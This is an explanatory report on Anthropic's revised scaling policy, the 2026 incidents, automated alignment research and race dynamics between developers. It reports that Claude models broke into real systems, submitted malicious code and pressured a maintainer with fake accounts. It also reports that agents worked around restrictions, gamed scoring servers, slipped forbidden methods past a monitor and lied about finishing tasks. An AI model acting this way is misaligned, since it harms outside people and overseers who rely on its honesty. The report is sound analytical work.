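Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the undefined levels, partly because it doubted that it could meet them alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible." Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe. But longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished.

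Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. The table lists both as they currently stand.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make catastrophe by small groups significantly more likely |
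| Replaces the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with RAND level 4 security |
| Has enough access and ability to sabotage important work | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
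| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Do ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, and test its models' alignment | A strong argument that covers thieves backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plans mostly describe work it will do, rather than the safety the recommendations would require it to achieve. Anthropic could therefore complete all the work it plans for the automated research threshold and still be unable to argue that its models were safe.

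Anthropic would go further and delay development in two cases. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would wait until it could make a strong argument for safety. It would also delay to match its competitors if it had strong evidence that all those at the same level could make such an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that both promises depend on knowledge a company rarely has about its rivals. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others are careful. The weaker safeguards therefore apply when the evidence about rivals is unclear.

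Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals and suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect those risks to lead to catastrophe.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, which the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal, which it set and assessed itself, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

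Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all released models and some internal ones. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Few developers explain their decisions to proceed in this much detail.

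Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's executives, board or trust can each judge that the public version omits such information. The trust can also request a review at any time.

Anthropic has invited some reviews that the policy did not yet require, and some have been critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A later review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed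 publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

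### How the threshold for automated AI research changed

Automated research is especially important to the policy because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold when a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case that identified how a misaligned model might cause harm and explained how the company had reduced those risks. It would reach a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, when a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

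On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as a precaution. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold close to the old AI R&D-5. A model would cross the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

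Under the current wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is if a model can replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. The second is if the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration looks likely.

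Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently:

one normal year = 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

two normal years in one = 9 × 9 = 81 times

An 18-fold increase in effective compute in one year would fall far short. Doubling every researcher's productivity probably would too, because progress also depends on the supply of chips.

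Version 3.4 also clarified that AI tools would not cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without the tools, and they restored it, they would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. This reading is sensible because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, but it means that Anthropic's research could become heavily dependent on AI before the threshold applied.

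Anthropic came very close to the threshold that summer. Its August report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in the unredacted version, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In early November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's published assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold by then. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

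On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast is prudent when evidence of acceleration arrives late. But Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, and Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

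Under the original policy, if a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have the required safeguards in place or stop. In November Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Outside review is compulsory for a report on a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not identified any existing model that had done so.

### The dispute over the dropped pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite at Anthropic, defended it as a response to a collective action problem. He argued that if one careful company stops while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do research on the best models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of it.

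Karnofsky also argues that when crossing a threshold could mean a ruinous pause, everyone at the company who assesses a model has a reason to find that it falls just short. Removing that penalty should make it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's November announcement gives this some support, since it declared the most serious threshold met within nine months of the change. But the consequences for the company were much milder than they would have been under the old rules, as critics had feared.

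Many of those critics objected mainly to how Anthropic had presented the promise. They said its staff had described the policy as binding, and people had trusted the company, or gone to work for it, on that understanding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. He also acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

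Williams and Freund were critical of the new policy at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the old commitment was firmer than it was. But they never expected the company to honour it. As they see it, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and play down the added risk, or drop the commitment openly. They prefer the last, especially since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish more.

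They still wanted more from Anthropic. They argue that it could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. Anthropic could have taken these steps regardless of what its competitors did, so the collective action problem does not explain why it didn't. They also argue that a company should campaign harder for regulation if it believes nothing else can solve the problem.

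In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. He would prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count. If a company follows its rules only when it agrees with them, outsiders still have to trust its judgement, which the rules were supposed to make less necessary.

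### When Claude acted on real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed both the error and misaligned behaviour by the models, which it said had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these cases.

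Another incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and reports that no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often recognised, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

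Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be due partly to better behaviour and partly to better recognition of tests, and the attack rate alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).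 Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic was open about most of this. It published findings that reflected badly on its models and called their behaviour misaligned, when it could have blamed only the configuration error. Its record on noticing problems is weaker, which limits a policy that depends on the company's own reports. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's August Risk Report disclosed a gap in its weapons classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

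The incidents also fell largely outside the policy's thresholds. The policy no longer mentions cyber operations, and its sabotage threshold concerns acts that could lead to a later global catastrophe. These intrusions were much smaller, but a company that corrects its mistakes along the way would need to act on early warnings like these.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, called the delay a pause in the general release of new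 advanced models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Amodei, who had called that autumn for the industry to slow down, described six weeks as "very substantial" given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

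The delay counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down while its rivals kept going. It also seems to have done the company little harm with investors, at least at first, since its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But Anthropic itself chose how long the delay would last, less than two weeks after raising $81 billion. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify what progress would be enough.

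## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect AI systems to help make later AI systems safe. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this most heavily. They want to build AI that can do alignment research about as well as people, then check its work and use the results to align a more capable successor. Researchers call this automated alignment research.

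OpenAI made the idea prominent in 2023 with its Superalignment team. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research at a human level, then have it solve the rest of the problem. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, discussed the plan that July on the podcast AXRP (2023).

Leike now works at Anthropic and still favours this approach. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that developers don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Leike reasons that if people could eventually solve the problem, so could the model.

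### How the loop would work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who are critical of the plan, describe it as a loop in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). People and a first AI system, Agent 0, look for ways to align a more capable Agent 1. They then estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, the developer uses Agent 1 to help align and assess Agent 2.

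| Step | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Build the first AI researcher | It is useful and isn't scheming |
| Have it study how to align its successor | The successor is only slightly more capable, so the problem is within the researcher's reach |
| Check the research | People can find the errors that matter, including honest mistakes |
| Estimate the risk from the successor | The estimate is accurate as well as low |
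| Put the successor to work, or stop | The developer really does stop if the estimate is bad, and people can still check the successor's research |

These conditions have to hold for every generation. Suppose a developer has a 95 percent chance (an invented figure) of judging each new model correctly. Its chance of getting through ten generations without a mistake is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Later work might uncover an earlier mistake, but a model that was hiding its aims would be taking part in that work and could undermine it.

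Bowkis and colleagues worry more about alignment research that looks convincing but contains an unnoticed error than about people and AI failing to find a way to align the next model. The developer would know about that failure, but an unnoticed error would lead it to deploy a misaligned model, believing it was safe.

### What AI systems can already do in research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives detailed figures on how one developer uses AI in its own work. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research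 staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so these results don't mean that real training runs will speed up nearly as much.

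Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. For the best model from five months earlier, the figure was 51 percent. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

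OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by its own measure, the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 days for every day worked by its research staff, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents could finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

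Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do a significant fraction of the research by the same date, which is less ambitious.

Both companies have an interest in looking advanced. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Still, the companies themselves published several of the least flattering numbers, and the trend is steep on almost every measure.

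Faster coding speeds up a project only until something else holds it back. If human checking takes a fifth of the time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes only five times faster. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. A company under pressure will want to shorten the checking, even though it is the part of the plan that protects everyone else.

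### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on an alignment problem from start to finish. The problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which stands in for how people can supervise an AI system more capable than they are.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open-weight models, a teacher with about half a billion weights and a student with about 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher labelled the training examples, some of them wrongly, and the student learned from those labels. A student that copied every mistake would be no better than its teacher. But the student had already learned a great deal in pre-training, and a good method might draw out that knowledge despite the bad labels.

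The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels, then a score of 70 percent with the teacher's labels means the student has recovered half the gap.

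Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. In the invented example, their student would score 64.6 percent.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum, code storage and a server that scored their attempts. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability, and left it to propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had recovered 97 percent of the gap, which would put the student in the example at 79.4 percent. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

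Some of the agents' methods were simple. One estimated the teacher's error rate on different kinds of examples and corrected its labels accordingly, which recovered 78 percent of the gap. A stranger method identified which examples the student already treated as similar and kept the half of the data where the teacher's labels best fit that pattern, which recovered 75 percent.

The comparison with the researchers slightly favors the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server, so they could gradually fit their methods to the test.

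The methods carried over only partly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their way of extracting the model's judgements was too crude, and they tested only one idea, so the failure isn't conclusive, but the 97 percent result has so far been shown only for two small models.

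The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted the tricks.

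People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for methods quickly and cheaply once they have a reliable score. It provides much less evidence about whether they could have chosen the problem or designed the score.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

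Anthropic's follow-up in August covered more kinds of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and beat proposals from 28 safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours each but, unlike the agents, couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results.

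In the part of the study that comes closest to the loop itself, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the safety gap with only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent.

That is a striking result for so little data, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the researchers' index of general capability, and the early Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final scores. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

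In the main study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In a few, an agent disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because these agents still tend to reveal an intention to cheat in their written reasoning. But the monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared blind spots.

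### When there is no reliable score

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a different model. Experts can verify the answer to a crisp task, but on a hard fuzzy task they may disagree or all make the same mistake. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because developers can't test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal.

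Training can make errors harder to find, because if people reward research that convinces them, the mistakes that remain will be the ones they tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would hardly think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples.

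Sound studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on one doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single study. The odds would then be 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming would be 33 percent. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

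Leike replies that researchers have already made much of the field measurable, for instance with the performance gap, automated audits and simulated attacks. Where no score exists, they could write detailed marking criteria or have agents replicate the most interesting findings many times. He adds that his team spends only a small part of its time on decisions that require research taste, so automating everything else would still help enormously.

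This argument is persuasive for faults that people know about and can test for. It is weaker for faults nobody has thought of, and replication by copies of one model won't expose an assumption they all share. Leike admits that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods would help people train agents for such tasks, so the failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 matters for the rest of the plan.

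### When the AI researcher is itself misaligned

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI system capable enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with the job, while a weaker one wouldn't succeed. They also argue that people would struggle to tell a real solution from a false one.

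A misaligned AI system doing alignment research could undermine it without doing anything dramatic. It could work well on everything except safety, or leave a subtle flaw in the training of its successor.

Leike thinks a workable middle ground exists. People can still read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. He expects models to improve gradually, which would let developers improve their safeguards alongside them. He also points to progress during 2025, when automated audits found each of several successive Claude models better aligned than the last. A modest amount of targeted training nearly eliminated one class of harmful behaviour by agents.

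He wrote that in January 2026, and in the following months models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real computer systems. Good results on the audited behaviours had therefore not prevented other kinds of misbehaviour. These failures were crude enough for people to discover, which fits Leike's view that models are still fairly easy to supervise. But OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

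The middle ground may also be narrow. Mythos Preview was far better than people at speeding up code while still worse than a researcher who was choosing well. AI research systems may never be human-level in every skill at once. By the time their judgement is good enough to run a research programme, much of their other work could be too fast or too complicated for people to follow.

### Faster alignment research, and faster everything else

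The same agents can also make AI more capable, and that work may be easier to automate than alignment research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) suggests that alignment may have fewer tasks whose outcomes researchers can safely use as feedback. Researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a test score, and a failure usually wastes only some compute, but a failed attempt to align a very capable model could do much more harm.

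AI could speed up both alignment and capabilities research and still leave the world less safe if it speeds up capabilities research more. Suppose that, without AI's help, alignment needs four more years of work and superintelligence is six years away. Alignment would be ready two years early. If AI doubles the speed of alignment research and quadruples the speed of capabilities research, alignment takes two years and superintelligence arrives in one and a half, six months before alignment is ready.

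Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each idea took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and remedies for those would take far longer to test.

The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, with people no longer involved. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve its own design could rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic also considers two other futures, one in which progress stalls and one in which AI does most of the development while people still set its direction and judge the results. It thinks the evidence points to the second. Anthropic is unsure how alignment would be solved if full self-improvement followed, and it warns that today's rare misbehaviour could compound as models build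 their successors.

OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. It concedes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that safety work may not keep pace. Its experience in August suggests that slowing work on one model doesn't necessarily slow research overall. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the computing power it assigned to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. Developers could correct the imbalance by reserving more computing power for alignment, but they would have to keep that promise better than OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

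### Results that would justify relying on the plan

Developers could test much of this before they hand important research over to AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues propose the table's tests of error-finding and judgement. The other tests are based on the gaps in Anthropic's experiments and on the objections above.

| What needs testing | How to test it | Result that would support the plan |
|---|---|---|
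| Finding errors | One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help | Reviewers find nearly all of them, including unfamiliar kinds |
| Judging evidence | Agents continue real research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends | They reach the conclusions that held up, with accurate estimates of their own uncertainty |
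| Lasting improvement | Researchers apply the agents' methods to a production model, then give it much more reinforcement learning | The gains persist on tests the agents never saw |
| Detecting sabotage | Researchers train some models to sabotage safety work and give them to assessors alongside ordinary ones | Assessors can reliably tell which are which |
| Keeping pace | The developer measures how much AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research | Alignment speeds up at least as much |

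The tests would have to be large. If reviewers found all 30 hidden errors in a test, they might still miss almost 10 percent of such errors. If they found all of 300, a developer could be 95 percent confident that the reviewers miss less than 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, the result would apply only to errors like those in the test.

Cryptographers have a similar difficulty, since the designer of a cipher may not see its weaknesses. They publish the design and usually let other experts attack it for years before anyone relies on it. AI developers could likewise let outsiders attack their checking methods, and set the passing scores before a new model is ready for use.

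## Why competing developers cut safety, and the 2026 calls to slow down

Outside testing of the kind cryptographers rely on takes time, and a developer that waits for it may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Economists call this a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off if they all waited, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading developers said that AI development should slow down, mostly on condition that others did too.

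### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so at *s* = 0.6 the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

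A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what it can then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

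*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*. Any more caution would let the follower overtake it, and any less would add risk for no benefit.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. With *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the probability falls to 40 percent. To win in the second case, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It already expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if the leader wins, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If two teams are level and there is any enmity between them, both abandon all precautions.

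### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. At µ = 1, the ablest possible team is ahead of the weakest by exactly as much as a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

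| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

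Their more surprising result is that knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capabilities or its rivals' chooses one level of safety for every race it might be in. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take more risk. In every column of the table, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When enmity is low, though, knowing everyone's capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be more careful.

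AI developers publish test scores with nearly every release, which puts them closest to the bottom row. Outside inspection need not make this worse, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead, and inspectors could report mainly on whether a company is taking the precautions it promised. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities makes it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements.

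### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a race with a single end point and no second chances, whereas real developers release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents. Armstrong and colleagues note that a fuller version could include uncertain information, varying enmity between teams, and a race that develops over time. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader suggested adding a government regulator. If the regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 percent, however close the race was.

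*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies would be more willing to cooperate if they trusted each other more, gained more from cooperating, lost less by cooperating when others don't, gained less by refusing when others do, and all faced greater harm if cooperation failed.

That last condition can change the nature of the problem. In an invented example, two equally capable companies have *e* = 0.5, and being careful is 99 percent safe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that races against a careful rival always wins. The table compares the case where racing is 90 percent safe with the case where it is only 40 percent safe.

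| Company A | Company B | Value to A if racing is 90% safe | Value to A if racing is 40% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Races | Careful | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Races | Races | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Careful | Races | 0.45 | 0.20 |

When racing is 90 percent safe, Company A does better by racing whatever Company B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and end up worse off than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and only an outside penalty or an enforceable agreement can get both companies to be careful. When racing is 40 percent safe, each company races only if it expects the other to, so trustworthy evidence that the other is being careful might be enough to keep both from racing. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the risk from racing exceeds about 26 percent.

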